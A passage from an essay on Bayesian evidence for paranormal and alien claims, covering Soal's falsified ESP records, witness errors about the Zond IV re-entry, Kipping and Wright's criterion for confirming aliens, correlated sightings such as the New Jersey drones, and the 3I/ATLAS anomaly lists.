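### What Soal did to the records

Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer at the University of London, ran the experiment. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes how he first made his name as a sceptic, with more than 120,000 card guesses that showed no sign of telepathy. His later experiments, with Basil Shackleton in 1941–43 and then with Mrs Stewart, were supposed to rule out cheating. Witnesses attended the Shackleton sessions, and after each one somebody posted a handwritten copy of the score sheets to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad.

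A participant, Gretl Albert, had reported seeing Soal change ones into fours and fives on a score sheet. Soal kept this out of print until 1960 by threatening to sue for libel. By then he had admitted that he no longer had the original Shackleton records, which he said he had lost on a train. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical traces of such changes in three of the 40 sittings, including the one Albert took part in.

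In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick, using the copies sent to Broad, found that the target numbers contained long sequences that Soal had used before. Some of the repeats had extra digits inserted, and nearly all of those digits were hits. Without them, according to *The ESP Experiments of Soal*, the scores fall to chance.

Those findings concern Shackleton. In 2000 the psychical researcher Donald West asked Markwick to examine the Stewart records, the source of Jaynes's numbers, with him. West's account, in Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, gives the total as over 33,000 guesses, not 37,100, with 25% correct. Most of the score sheets were copies that Soal had made years later. Some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and Soal's assistant Frederick Bateman said his own signature on one sheet was forged. On the few sheets that Markwick identified as originals, some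 of the digits that had produced hits did not match the others in ink or alignment. West concluded that none of Soal's experiments with Mrs Stewart can be trusted. Nobody can now say whether she had any ability. Another researcher later tested her and got only chance results, but by then she had reportedly lost her powers.

Jaynes died in 1998, before West and Markwick began work on the Stewart records, and his verdict held up well, though he had reached it knowing of evidence against Soal that critics had already published. His calculation would have given the same answer if Soal had been honest and Mrs Stewart had been a telepath. Jaynes accepted this, writing that people who are reasoning perfectly well can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

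### What honest witnesses saw when Zond IV burned up

Jaynes's "deception" includes honest mistakes, and for UFOs these matter more than fraud. Mistakes are also easier to measure when investigators know what was in the sky. At about 9:45 p.m. on 3 March 1968, hundreds of people between Kentucky and Pennsylvania saw a procession of fiery objects with golden-orange tails. The objects were pieces of Zond IV, a Soviet spacecraft, or of its rocket, breaking up on re-entry.

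The planetary scientist William Hartmann studied the reports for the Condon Report, a University of Colorado investigation of UFOs that the US Air Force had paid for. The Air Force had 78 of them. About 30 were complete enough for Hartmann, in *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, to compare with what had really happened:

| What witnesses reported | Reports, out of about 30 | What was there |
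|---|---|---|
| No sound | 20 | Correct |
| A "formation" | 17 | Debris that happened to keep a pattern |
| Less than 20 miles away | 13 | Far more distant |
| Perhaps a meteor or re-entry | 12 | Correct |
| A rocket, cigar or saucer shape | 7 | Points of light with tails |
| A curve or change of direction | 6 | A steady path |
| Windows | 3 | None |

One witness described a fuselage of flat sheets that looked riveted together, with squarish windows lit from inside. Another said the object was at treetop height, a few yards away. A woman signalled to the objects in Morse code with a flashlight, then felt an overpowering urge to sleep and noticed her dog whimpering between two trash cans.

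Hartmann called the most common mistake about shape the "airship effect". People who see several lights moving together tend to imagine a dark body joining them and take the lights for its windows. This happened before anyone had heard of flying saucers. When a train of fireballs crossed Canada and the United States in 1913, one witness reported "a large aeroplane or dirigible, with two tiers of lights".

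The agents could have been mistaken without several rare things going wrong together. Among people who saw the Zond IV re-entry and filed a full report, about one in four described a rocket, cigar or saucer, and one in ten described windows. Witnesses commonly add false structure once something suitable appears in the sky, so the illustrative 0.001 for error in the triangle table is sensible only if suitable sights are rare.

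The worst reports are also overrepresented in the files. The two longest volunteered accounts described a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows and a fiery tail. Witnesses who recognised a re-entry wrote little, and investigators had to ask some of them for their reports. Hartmann called this the "excitedness effect". Because of it, e should be estimated from the reports that reach an investigator, not from all witnesses.

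A smaller case suggests that even an experienced interviewer would not have spotted the bad accounts. On 28 September 1967 Hartmann watched what was almost certainly debris from a Titan rocket re-enter over Arizona, and he asked through a local newspaper for other people's observations. Of the 15 people who telephoned, about a quarter gave accurate accounts and about a quarter were seriously wrong. The most misleading report came from an articulate woman who seemed an astute observer. She said clearly that the object had come down between her and some mountains a few miles away.

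Zond IV is only a limited guide to the triangle. Its witnesses saw distant lights at night, and the airship effect does not easily explain how lights could look like a matte-black surface that appears evenly warm through thermal equipment. The comparison is closer for errors in distance and speed. Typical errors about Zond IV exceeded a factor of ten, and a fivefold error would be enough to bring the triangle's actual speed below the level that causes a sonic boom. But most Zond IV witnesses thought the objects were nearer than they were, while the agents would have to have overestimated the triangle's distance. That error is quite possible, since people have no scale for judging an unfamiliar object, but the Zond IV reports are not evidence that it is the usual one.

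Hartmann cites R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War and found that witnesses were generally right that something had happened at a particular place, though they could be wildly wrong about what it was. Hartmann himself finds it credible that mistakes and hoaxes account for every UFO report, but he does not claim to have proved it.

### Causes that nobody has listed

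So far, e has included only causes that somebody can name. Hartmann tried to list the things that lead to UFO reports, from mirages and candle-powered balloons to motes on the eye, but gave up on making the list complete. Something he saw from an airliner had shown him why. A grey, blurred disk passed in the opposite direction, and he was shaken enough to start taking notes. When he looked up again, he saw an ordinary airliner moving the same way. Then his pilot banked, the exhaust from the engine under the wing came between him and the other airliner, and it turned into a grey disk. If the pilot had flown straight on, Hartmann would have reported an object he could not identify, and the right explanation would probably not have been on anyone's list.

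Unknown causes include undiscovered natural processes and odd combinations of familiar things. Astronomers who look for life on other planets have the same problem. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping, 2026) collects signs of life that scientists first thought were almost unmistakable but that later turned out to have other possible explanations. In 1906 *The New York Times* announced life on Mars because of its "canals", which were illusions. In 2020 researchers proposed the gas phosphine as a sign of life with no known false positives on rocky planets. Soon afterwards another team reported it on Venus, and by 2024 others had suggested several ways for it to form there without life. Scientists had treated narrow-band radio signals as a hallmark of technology since 1959, but in 2024 researchers proposed that cold clouds of hydrogen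 could emit them too, which might explain the "Wow!" signal of 1977.

Wright makes the same point about odd objects in space, arguing that theorists are clever and that something inexplicable at first may soon have so many natural explanations that there are too few data to test them all. Such explanations aren't necessarily true, and some of the proposals for Venus may well be wrong. Still, the history is a reason not to set the probability of an unknown natural cause near zero just because nobody can think of one today.

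### Why aliens are hard to test for

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, tried to put unknown causes into the mathematics. They imagine an experimenter who examines a target and records either a detection or nothing. Two numbers describe the experiment. One, written c here, is the chance of a detection from some other cause, and plays the part of e. The other, t, is the chance of detecting aliens that are really there. Even if aliens exist, they need not be present at every target, and Kipping and Wright treat every fraction between 0 and 1 as equally probable at the start, so the average is one half. After one target, the Bayes factor for aliens is:

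1 + (t / 2) × (1/c − 1) for a detection

1 − t / 2 for no detection

With perfect sensitivity (t = 1) and an illustrative c of 0.001, a single detection has a Bayes factor of about 500. That is half the 1/e limit, because on average only half the targets would have aliens.

Without limits on what aliens can do, sufficiently advanced ones could be behind anything, from the state of the universe to a door that swings at night. If "aliens could have done this" counts as a detection, then every observation is a detection whether or not aliens exist, so c and the Bayes factor are both 1. Sufficiently elusive aliens could also escape any search, as life on Mars could by staying deep underground. Then t is 0, and the Bayes factor is again 1 whatever the experimenter finds. Kipping and Wright call such experiments "impotent" because no result could change anyone's mind.

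This may be too extreme, since aliens could be hard to find without being impossible to find. But any particular value, such as t = 0.01, needs assumptions about how evasive aliens are in general, and nobody has data on that. A network of cameras could test a more specific hypothesis, such as that visitors fly black triangles near secure sites in the western United States several times a year. That hypothesis is testable because it rules things out, but each thing it rules out also lowers its prior.

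Kipping and Wright therefore recommend asking instead whether any known process, apart from aliens, can explain the data. "Known process" covers inanimate nature, life on Earth and human technology. This question has a definite answer in many cases, and a negative answer would be a discovery of some kind. The cause could then be aliens or something non-alien that nobody knows about yet, such as a breakthrough human craft or an undiscovered natural process.

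### The 9.09% criterion

Let u be the probability that an unknown non-alien cause is responsible, supposing that no known cause is. Let k be the odds, after the data, that no known cause is responsible. Kipping and Wright show that the odds for aliens against everything else are:

odds for aliens = (1 − u) / (u + 1/k)

In the best case, everyone is certain that no known cause will do. Then k is infinite and 1/k disappears, so the odds are (1 − u) / u. If scientists require odds of more than 10 to 1 before they announce aliens, u has to be less than 1 in 11, or 9.09%. If they require 99 to 1, u has to be less than 1%. (The 9% in the first example is the same fraction by coincidence. There the odds were 1 to 10, and here they are 10 to 1.)

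The requirement gets stricter when doubt remains about known causes. If k is 100, u must be below about 8.2%. If k is 10 or less, no value of u is small enough.

Kipping and Wright apply this to UFOs, starting with an observer who is never wrong and never lies. A sighting by this observer establishes only that they could not identify the object. Nobody knows about every balloon, bird, drone and spy satellite, so the probability of some other cause is far higher than 9.09%, and the case for aliens fails.

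Second, suppose that the object did something no known thing can do. Then u might be small, depending on what it did. This is the best kind of case for believers, and the agents' account would be such a case if the triangle flew as they described.

Third, real observers make mistakes, so c is not zero, and one would have to measure it. One could put observers somewhere without aliens and count their false sightings. But if aliens visit often and everywhere, there is no such place, unless one assumes the answer at the start. Kipping and Wright conclude that nobody could confirm aliens this way without a method of measuring c and t, though they do not say that the problem has no solution.

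The Zond IV reports offer a partial solution. Hartmann knew what that object was, so he could count the false details people added to it without first ruling out aliens elsewhere in the sky. Tests with drones at known distances and speeds would allow the same count for accounts like the agents'. They would supply only part of c, because they would not show how often people see suitable objects.

The triangle report falls far short of the criterion even before u is considered. On the illustrative figures, the odds that something other than error, a hoax or a secret human craft caused the report are about 1 to 160, and the criterion requires odds of more than 10 to 1.

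### Can anything confirm aliens?

Read literally, the criterion seems to make confirmation depend on people's prior beliefs. Anyone who starts with u at 50% can never reach odds of 10 to 1 for aliens, however good the data. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* calls reaching those odds fundamentally impossible in this case.

The result depends on an assumption in the derivation. Kipping and Wright take it that the data bear only on whether a known cause is responsible, and cannot favour aliens over an unknown non-alien cause or the reverse. Under that assumption, u never changes, and the conclusion follows. But data sometimes do favour one over the other. Let d be the Bayes factor for aliens against unknown non-alien causes. In the best case, the odds for aliens become:

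odds for aliens = d × (1 − u) / u

Someone who starts with u at 99% can then reach 10 to 1 if d is 990. Any u below 100% leaves some room to reach those odds if the evidence is of the right sort. The criterion is correct for evidence that shows only that something is strange, since such evidence cannot raise the odds to 10 to 1 for aliens unless u was already low.

The instrument readings imagined earlier for the triangle are an example. With the first set of illustrative priors used there (1 in 10,000 for aliens, 1 in 1,000 for an unknown natural cause and 1 in 100,000 for a breakthrough human craft), u is about 91%, ten times too high for the criterion. But with the same illustrative likelihoods, the confirmed flight is much more probable with aliens than with an unknown natural process. That makes d about 50 and the odds for aliens about 5 to 1, which is better than the criterion would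 allow but still short of 10 to 1. If further readings ruled out natural processes altogether, the odds would rise to 10 to 1 at most, because a breakthrough human craft would give the same readings.

A large d requires evidence that unknown causes would hardly ever produce. Kipping and Wright's example is an information-rich radio message from space. Kipping suggests a laser that spells out π to 100 places in binary pulses. Kipping and Wright treat u as already tiny for such signals, but treating d as enormous gives the same result. Evidence of this kind would be harder to get from a craft near Earth, because humans also know π. The information would have to be something that no human or human-built machine could have supplied.

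Kipping calculates that if nobody knows how often life occurs or how often unknown processes imitate it, a survey would need at least 10,000 planets before it could give strong evidence of life, which he defines as a Bayes factor above 10. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would examine about 25. He proposes dividing the planets into two groups, one where life should be more common, with imitations equally common in both. If a possible sign of life turns up much more often in one group, imitations cannot explain the difference. With 24 planets, 24% of the possible outcomes would then give strong evidence of life, and with 76 or more planets at least half would.

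Using this method on sightings would require two groups of places or times that unknown causes affect equally but alien visitors affect unequally. Nobody knows where visitors would prefer to appear, so we have no good way to choose the groups. The method suits secret aircraft better because they fly from bases, and reports of them should be more frequent near those bases while the programme is running. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if people near the bases watched the sky no more closely than people elsewhere and had no more sensors pointed at it.

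## Why many weak reports may not add up to strong evidence

No single report can have a Bayes factor above the 1/e limit, but witnesses have filed thousands of reports, and the Bayes factors of independent reports multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that nine witnesses in different places each report a strange craft, and that each report is three times as probable if aliens are visiting as if they are not. The combined Bayes factor is 3⁹, or 19,683. If the prior probability of alien visitation is 1 in 10,000, the nine reports together raise it to about 66%, although none of them would be persuasive alone.

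The arithmetic is sound, and scientists rely on it whenever they repeat a measurement. But multiplying the Bayes factors is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether aliens were visiting, learning of one report would not change the probability of the others.

### When one cause produces all nine reports

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that, without aliens, one ordinary cause produced all nine reports. It could be a rocket launch that all nine people saw, or a television programme that sent them outside to look up. Let c be the chance of such a cause and n the number of reports. Let b be the probability of each report when there are no aliens and no shared cause. To keep the formula simple, assume that visiting aliens would be certain to lead to every report, which makes b one third. Then:

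P(all n reports | no aliens) = c + (1 − c) × bⁿ

Bayes factor = 1 / [c + (1 − c) × bⁿ]

For nine reports, bⁿ is about 0.00005, so the 0.01 from the shared cause makes up nearly all of the denominator. The Bayes factor falls from 19,683 to about 100, and the posterior from 66% to about 1%. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Reports | Bayes factor, independent | Posterior | Bayes factor, 1% chance of a shared cause | Posterior |
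|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% | 2.9 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.3% | 21 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% | 71 | 0.7% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 66% | 99.5 | 1% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% | 100 | 1% |

The Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the chance of a shared cause, however many reports come in. For the nine reports to make alien visitation as likely as not, c would have to be below about 1 in 20,000.

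Reports from unrelated sources keep much more of their strength. If the nine reports came in three groups of three, each with a separate 1% chance of a shared cause, each group would have an illustrative Bayes factor of about 21. Together, the groups would have a factor of about 9,800, half the original figure, and the posterior would be about 50%. But a further 1% chance of a cause affecting all three groups would bring the combined factor back down to about 100.

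### Unanimous witnesses

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that agreement can even lower the probability of a hypothesis. In their model of police line-ups, based on earlier experiments, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, so each identification has a Bayes factor of about 4. They then supposed that one line-up in 100 was biased, perhaps because nobody else in it fitted the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up would pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect was guilty.

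If a suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. More unanimous witnesses then lower it, to about 88% after five and 52% after thirteen. This is because honest witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person, so thirteen identifications in a row would happen in only about one in 5,000 fair line-ups with a guilty suspect, but in a quarter of biased ones. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

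They also apply the formula for a shared cause to a computer test for prime numbers. Each run of the test lets a non-prime through at most one time in four, so 64 runs should let one through less than once in 10³⁸ times. But a cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program so that every number passes. They put the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion, and more runs can't reduce the risk below that.

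The Bayes factor in the table levels off instead of falling because the calculation assumes that a real craft would always lead to a matching report. Real witnesses are less consistent, and those who watched Zond IV burn up disagreed about its shape and distance. A large set of UFO reports that agreed on every detail would therefore suggest that the witnesses shared a source, such as a film they had all seen.

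### The New Jersey drones

Thousands of people reported drones in the north-eastern United States at the end of 2024. According to *Are New Jersey's Mysterious Drones Really Back?* (Drachman, 2026), the first sightings were on 13 November near Picatinny Arsenal, an Army site in New Jersey, and later ones were near Donald Trump's golf club at Bedminster. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips. Federal agencies said in a joint statement that the tips had produced about 100 leads, and that people had been seeing lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Investigators confirmed few drones. In January 2025 President Trump said the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the flights for research and other purposes.

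The 5,000 tips would be overwhelming evidence of something unusual if they were independent, even if each one were very weak, but they had at least two causes in common. One was ordinary air traffic. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, and that thousands fly on any given day. The other was the news, which gave people a reason to look up and the word "drone" for what they saw. New Jersey has more than nine million residents, so 5,000 tips would result if fewer than one in 1,800 of them misjudged a light and reported it.

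Stewart International Airport, in New York, closed its runways for about an hour on 13 December after a report of a drone. Drachman thinks the closure leaves little doubt that people were not imagining things. But a cautious airport would close its runways for a mistaken report as well as for a real drone, so the closure adds little to the report itself. Sightings became less frequent in mid-January, which would happen if the flights had stopped or if the public had lost interest.

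One official explanation mostly involves mistakes and the other involves a real programme, but both could be true if a few approved flights started the story and mistaken sightings of ordinary aircraft kept it going. New Jersey residents began reporting quiet, low-flying drones again in late 2026, and Drachman notes that many now share their sightings on Reddit. Each new post makes another more likely, regardless of what is in the sky.

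### What a remainder of unexplained cases shows

Believers often rely on the reports that investigators could not explain. Project Blue Book analysed about 12,000 reports, and 6% remained unexplained, according to Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) in *The Search for Technosignatures*. That is about 720 cases.

Some reports would remain unexplained even if every report had an ordinary cause. An investigator can match a report to Venus or an airliner because there are records of where they were, but nobody records the positions of birds and plastic bags. dynomight makes this point about a 2022 government review, which attributed only six of 510 reports to such clutter. Investigators can seldom prove that clutter caused a report, so it probably caused many of the unexplained ones as well. Vidal and colleagues write that a secret military device may also be impossible to rule out.

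If each ordinary report had, for example, a 6% chance of lacking the detail needed to identify its cause, 12,000 such reports would leave about 720 unexplained cases even if none involved aliens. Unexplained cases would be evidence for aliens only if there were more of them than missing data would produce, or if they were strange in ways that missing data cannot account for.

A collection of 12,000 sightings will certainly contain some very strange accounts. On the illustrative figures used for the triangle, about 0.18% of all sightings lead to an account like the agents', so the collection would include about 21 of them. Alien craft, which are behind one sighting in 10,000 on those figures, would cause an average of 0.12 of the 21. A book of these accounts would be impressive even if aliens had never visited, so the existence of such accounts is almost no evidence of alien visits. The illustrative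 posterior for the triangle stays at 0.6%, because that is already the alien share of all accounts like it.

### The oddities of 3I/ATLAS

The same fault can occur within a single case, when someone picks out its strangest details. On 1 July 2025 the ATLAS telescope survey reported 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to pass through the Solar System from interstellar space. Later that month Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine considerations in favour of an artificial and possibly hostile origin. They called the paper largely a teaching exercise, and wrote that the object was by far most likely natural, probably a comet.

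The table lists five of the nine. The replies come from Tinieblas y estrellas' *3I/ATLAS. A cat on my balcony* (2025), a blog post by a researcher in Tenerife.

| Oddity | Probability by chance | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Its orbit lies within 5 degrees of the Earth's orbital plane, but it travels the opposite way to the planets | 0.2% | Travelling the same way as the planets would have made a visit easier |
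| It passes near Venus, Mars and Jupiter | 0.005% | Any path in that plane would pass near some planet, and the Venus pass is not close |
| The Sun hides it from Earth when it is nearest the Sun, the best moment to brake | 7% | It could brake a month early or late and lose only about 3% of the benefit |
| It is too large to be an asteroid | very small | Astronomers think it is a comet |
| It shows no sign of releasing gas | no figure | Most comets release no visible gas that far from the Sun |

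Multiplying the three percentages gives about 1 in 140 million. Loeb told The Debrief that, with all the anomalies combined, the probability that the object belongs with the known comets is "extremely small".

The researcher in Tenerife shows the flaw in this reasoning by applying it to himself. He is 1.94 metres tall (1% of people), has a squint (3%) and a harmless condition called Gilbert's syndrome (4%), and lives on a small island (1%). Multiplying these gives about 1 in 10 million, so by the same reasoning he would be 99.99999% likely to be an alien in disguise. The calculation fails because everyone has some unusual traits, and he chose which ones to count after seeing which he had.

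Suppose, for illustration, that astronomers can measure 200 independent features of a comet, and that each has a 1% chance of being odd enough to list as an anomaly. An ordinary comet would have two such features on average, and about one in seven would have four or more. Multiplying the 1% chances for four odd features gives 1 in 100 million, even though about one ordinary comet in seven would have at least that many.

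The second fault is that a list of improbable features gives only half of a Bayes factor, because it covers how rarely a comet would have them but not how often a spacecraft would. 3I/ATLAS's orbit near the planets' plane is supposed to suit visitors who want to reach the planets. Its approach from the direction of the galaxy's crowded centre is supposed to suit visitors who want to escape notice, although an object in the planets' plane is easier to notice. The NESS's *What Happened to Comet 3I/Atlas* (2026) points out that Loeb treated the first interstellar object, ʻOumuamua, as suspicious because it came close to Earth, and 3I/ATLAS as suspicious because it did not. If visitors might do either, an object's distance from Earth is little evidence of visitors.

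The Tenerife researcher accepts only the Jupiter encounter as a genuine coincidence. Hibberd and colleagues put its probability at 2.2%, which is unremarkable for the strongest item left from a list of nine.

### What astronomers have learned about 3I/ATLAS since

Hibberd and colleagues did make a testable prediction, that any arrival at Earth would come between 21 November and 5 December 2025, but nothing arrived. The object had meanwhile grown a tail, and Loeb himself co-wrote, in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026), that observations had established cometary activity. Images from the Hubble telescope gave a size of around 2.8 kilometres or less, according to ExplorersWeb, while Loeb had suggested 46. BGR's *New Studies Can Explain Why Comet 3I/Atlas Isn't An Alien (Probably)* covers a study led by T. Marshall Eubanks, which found that the slight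 non-gravitational push on the object was typical of comets. Astronomers also listened for radio transmissions, but neither *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) nor *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) reports good evidence of technology.

IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Shock* reports that Loeb's list nevertheless grew to 15 items. IFLScience notes that he counted the new tail as an anomaly, along with an "anti-tail" that points towards the Sun. The astronomer Jason Wright replied that anti-tails are rare among comets but hardly unique. The original list had included the absence of gas. If that absence makes a spacecraft more probable, finding gas has to make one less probable.

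Some features of 3I/ATLAS are unusual, including its isotopes (variants of the same chemical element). *New Revelations About the Origin of Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (Williams, 2026) describes evidence that it formed in extreme cold. But Loeb compared it with comets from our own Solar System and one earlier interstellar comet, and a comet from another star would probably look odd by that standard.

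Failing to find signs of technology is informative only if the searches could have found them. *The Robots are Coming* (Rogers et al., 2026) gives a reason to think some searches could, because existing survey software picks out the sports car that SpaceX launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018. The paper concludes that nothing in its data suggests the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS is artificial.

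### The guns that failed to smoke

Astronomers observed 3I/ATLAS for months with good instruments. For UFOs in general, dynomight starts with assumptions that strongly favor believers. dynomight assumes a 50% prior for alien aircraft, and a probability of several pilots reporting the same strange object at once of 0.09 if there are alien aircraft and 0.01 if there are not. Such a report has a Bayes factor of 9 and raises the probability of alien aircraft to 90%.

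dynomight accepts the calculation but still thinks alien aircraft very unlikely, because it leaves out everything that nobody has seen. Videos are always grainy and distant. No strange craft has flown alongside a passenger jet for hundreds of people to study. Rumours of clear photographs never end in a leak, and whistleblowers have always heard about the recovered craft from somebody else. No local government anywhere has captured one and posted pictures. dynomight calls these the "billions of guns that failed to smoke".

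Under Bayes' rule, the absence of clear evidence is itself evidence. If no aliens are visiting, we would almost certainly have no clear evidence of them. Suppose, for illustration, that if aliens were visiting, there would be a 1% chance of having no clear evidence by now. The absence then has a Bayes factor of 0.01, which reduces odds of 9 to 1 in favor of visitation to about 1 to 11, and the posterior probability from 90% to about 8%.

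A large number of reports can therefore also weaken the case for alien visitation. Suppose that, if aliens are here, they caused all n weak reports, and that each visit had a 1 in 1,000 chance, q, of leaving a clear photograph or some wreckage. The chance of finding nothing clear is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The value of q is illustrative. The table combines this with the earlier illustrative figures, a Bayes factor of 3 for each report and a 1% chance of a shared cause.

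| Reports from aliens | Chance of no clear evidence | Bayes factor for aliens | Bayes factor if there is a 10% chance that visitors avoid exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | about 99 | about 99 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 37 | about 43 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | about 0.7 | about 11 |

The reports add no further support once their combined factor reaches 100, but every extra visit is another chance for clear evidence to appear. On these illustrative figures, more than about 4,600 reports without clear evidence would count against alien visitation. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) gives a general version of the paradox, in which one more weak result in favour of a hypothesis can make it less probable if a true hypothesis should have produced a strong result by then.

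A believer in alien visits can explain the lack of physical evidence by attributing only a handful of reports to aliens, since a few visits could easily leave nothing behind. But then something else caused nearly all the reports, so their number no longer supports the alien explanation.

### Visitors who avoid exposure

The usual reply is that aliens may not want to be seen clearly. One of dynomight's readers suggests that they could have camouflage that makes their craft look blurry and distant. This reply is better than it sounds, because the missing photographs are not independent either. A single policy of keeping away from cameras would explain why there are none. If s is the chance that visitors have such a policy and always succeed in following it, then:

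P(no clear evidence | aliens) = s + (1 − s) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The absence of clear evidence can therefore lower the odds by at most a factor of 1/s, however many visits there were. With the illustrative s of 10% in the last column of the table, that limit is a factor of 10.

But the policy has to allow thousands of faint glimpses while preventing every clear one, since visitors who hid completely would not explain the reports. Hanson, Vinding and Yudkowsky disagree about this half-hiding, and someone who thinks it very improbable should use a much smaller s. It may not need to be deliberate. People who try to be punctual are two minutes late far more often than two hours late, and visitors who hid imperfectly would likewise mostly reveal themselves only a little. This explains why faint glimpses would outnumber clear ones, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why none of 5,000 lapses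 would be large.

dynomight also compares UFOs with Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature that people claim to see in North American forests. Few people take Bigfoot seriously now that every hiker carries a camera and nobody has a close-up video. The comparison is not entirely fair to UFOs, because a phone takes a poor picture of even an ordinary drone a long way off. The lack of wreckage is stronger evidence than the lack of good phone footage.

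### The *Nimitz* incident

dynomight concedes that some incidents, which several sensors or several groups of people recorded at the same time, "just don't have a clear conventional explanation". The best known is the 2004 *Nimitz* encounter. Besides the *Princeton*'s radar contacts, the crews of two Navy fighters described a white object shaped like a Tic Tac mint, and another crew later filmed something in infrared.

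Reports from different kinds of sources are stronger evidence because one ordinary cause is less likely to explain them all. A fault in the ship's radar could produce many false contacts, but it could not make a pilot see a white object. As an illustration, suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that one ordinary cause produced all the evidence is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100. The limit on the Bayes factor rises from 100 to 100,000, which is enough to overcome the prior. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the *Nimitz* case for the same reasons as the New Jersey tips.

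The sources were still not fully independent. According to the pilots, the ship directed the fighters towards its radar contacts, and the crew that made the video took off after hearing what the first crews had seen. People who search an area expecting something strange are more likely to find something that looks strange, such as a balloon.

Combining the reports also strengthens only the claim they all support, that a real object was there. That object could have been a drone, a balloon or a secret aircraft. The pilots' accounts and the camera footage do not confirm the radar operator's recollection of accelerations of thousands of g. Vidal and colleagues mention such accelerations only with the caveat that well-calibrated instruments would need to confirm them.

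The *Nimitz* case is also famous because it is one of the best from decades of military flying. Among so many flights, a radar fault and a puzzling sighting will sometimes happen on the same day. We can't easily tell how often, because nobody publishes a count of the days when radar operators sent pilots to look and the pilots found nothing.

Automatic observatories could supply that count. Vidal and colleagues describe the Galileo Project, which Loeb founded in 2021 to watch the whole sky with optical and infrared cameras, passive radar, microphones and magnetometers. Software compares each object with known aircraft and other common causes. Because the instruments can fail in different ways, their simultaneous readings of an object would be much closer to independent than the *Nimitz* records. The instruments also record ordinary objects, which witnesses seldom report. A separate team briefly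 took similar equipment to a supposed UAP hotspot and found one ambiguous source of ionising radiation. With so many instruments running, an ordinary patch of desert might well produce one odd reading too.

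## When a near-certain prior is a mistake

Data from automatic observatories can change someone's mind only if their prior allows for what the data might show. A strong prior helped physicists when OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, because they kept checking the equipment. But some priors are so strong that no observation could correct them, and people can hold one without noticing.

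### Priors of 0 and 1

Let p be the prior of a hypothesis, a the likelihood of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and b its likelihood if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior = (p × a) / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

If p is 0, the numerator is 0, and so is the posterior, however large a is. If p is 1, the term containing b disappears and leaves a / a, which is 1. Evidence cannot change either prior. Someone with a prior of 0 may also see something that could happen only if the hypothesis were true. Then b is 0 too, and the formula becomes 0 / 0, which has no answer.

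The remedy is Cromwell's rule, under which nothing that evidence could in principle bear on gets a probability of 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley thought that even a Moon made of green cheese deserved a probability of perhaps one in a million. If he gave it zero, he would have to go on disbelieving it even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese. The rule does not cover matters of pure logic, such as whether a triangle has three sides.

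A prior of 1 in 10^30 obeys the rule, but in practice it is nearly as rigid as 0. Evidence would need a Bayes factor of about 10^30 to bring the hypothesis to even odds, and the 1/e limit then requires evidence that would appear by mistake less than once in 10^30 times. No human observer is that reliable. Someone who watched a craft land on the lawn would have to allow for a dream, a hallucination or an elaborate joke. If the combined chance of those is, for illustration, one in a billion, these are the highest posteriors the landing could produce:

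| Prior (illustrative) | Highest posterior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10^30 | about 1 in 10^21 |
| 1 in 10^12 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | about 99.9% |

Looking for longer would not help if one hallucination could account for everything the observer saw.

Evidence sometimes overcomes a prior of 1 in 10^30. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has about that chance, yet someone who watches the tosses and writes them down is right to believe the result. As with Laplace's numbered tickets, a mistake would hardly ever produce that exact sequence, but a dream or a joke could easily take the form of aliens on the lawn.

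### The man who would not believe the sky

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 blog post, takes the problem to an extreme. A shabby stranger asks a passer-by for five dollars. He says that the universe is a computer simulation, that he comes from outside it, and that in return he will save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The passer-by refuses, answering that the chance of one person having that much influence is about one in a googolplex.

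The stranger then tears open the sky, showing his giant image in a gap edged with blue fire, and people in the next street scream. The passer-by accepts that the stranger has unusual powers but still doesn't believe his promise. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so overcoming a prior of 1 in 10^30 would take about 100 bits, which human eyes can easily supply. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take something like 10^100 bits. Nobody could ever receive that much, because the chance that the passer-by's neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the scene would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

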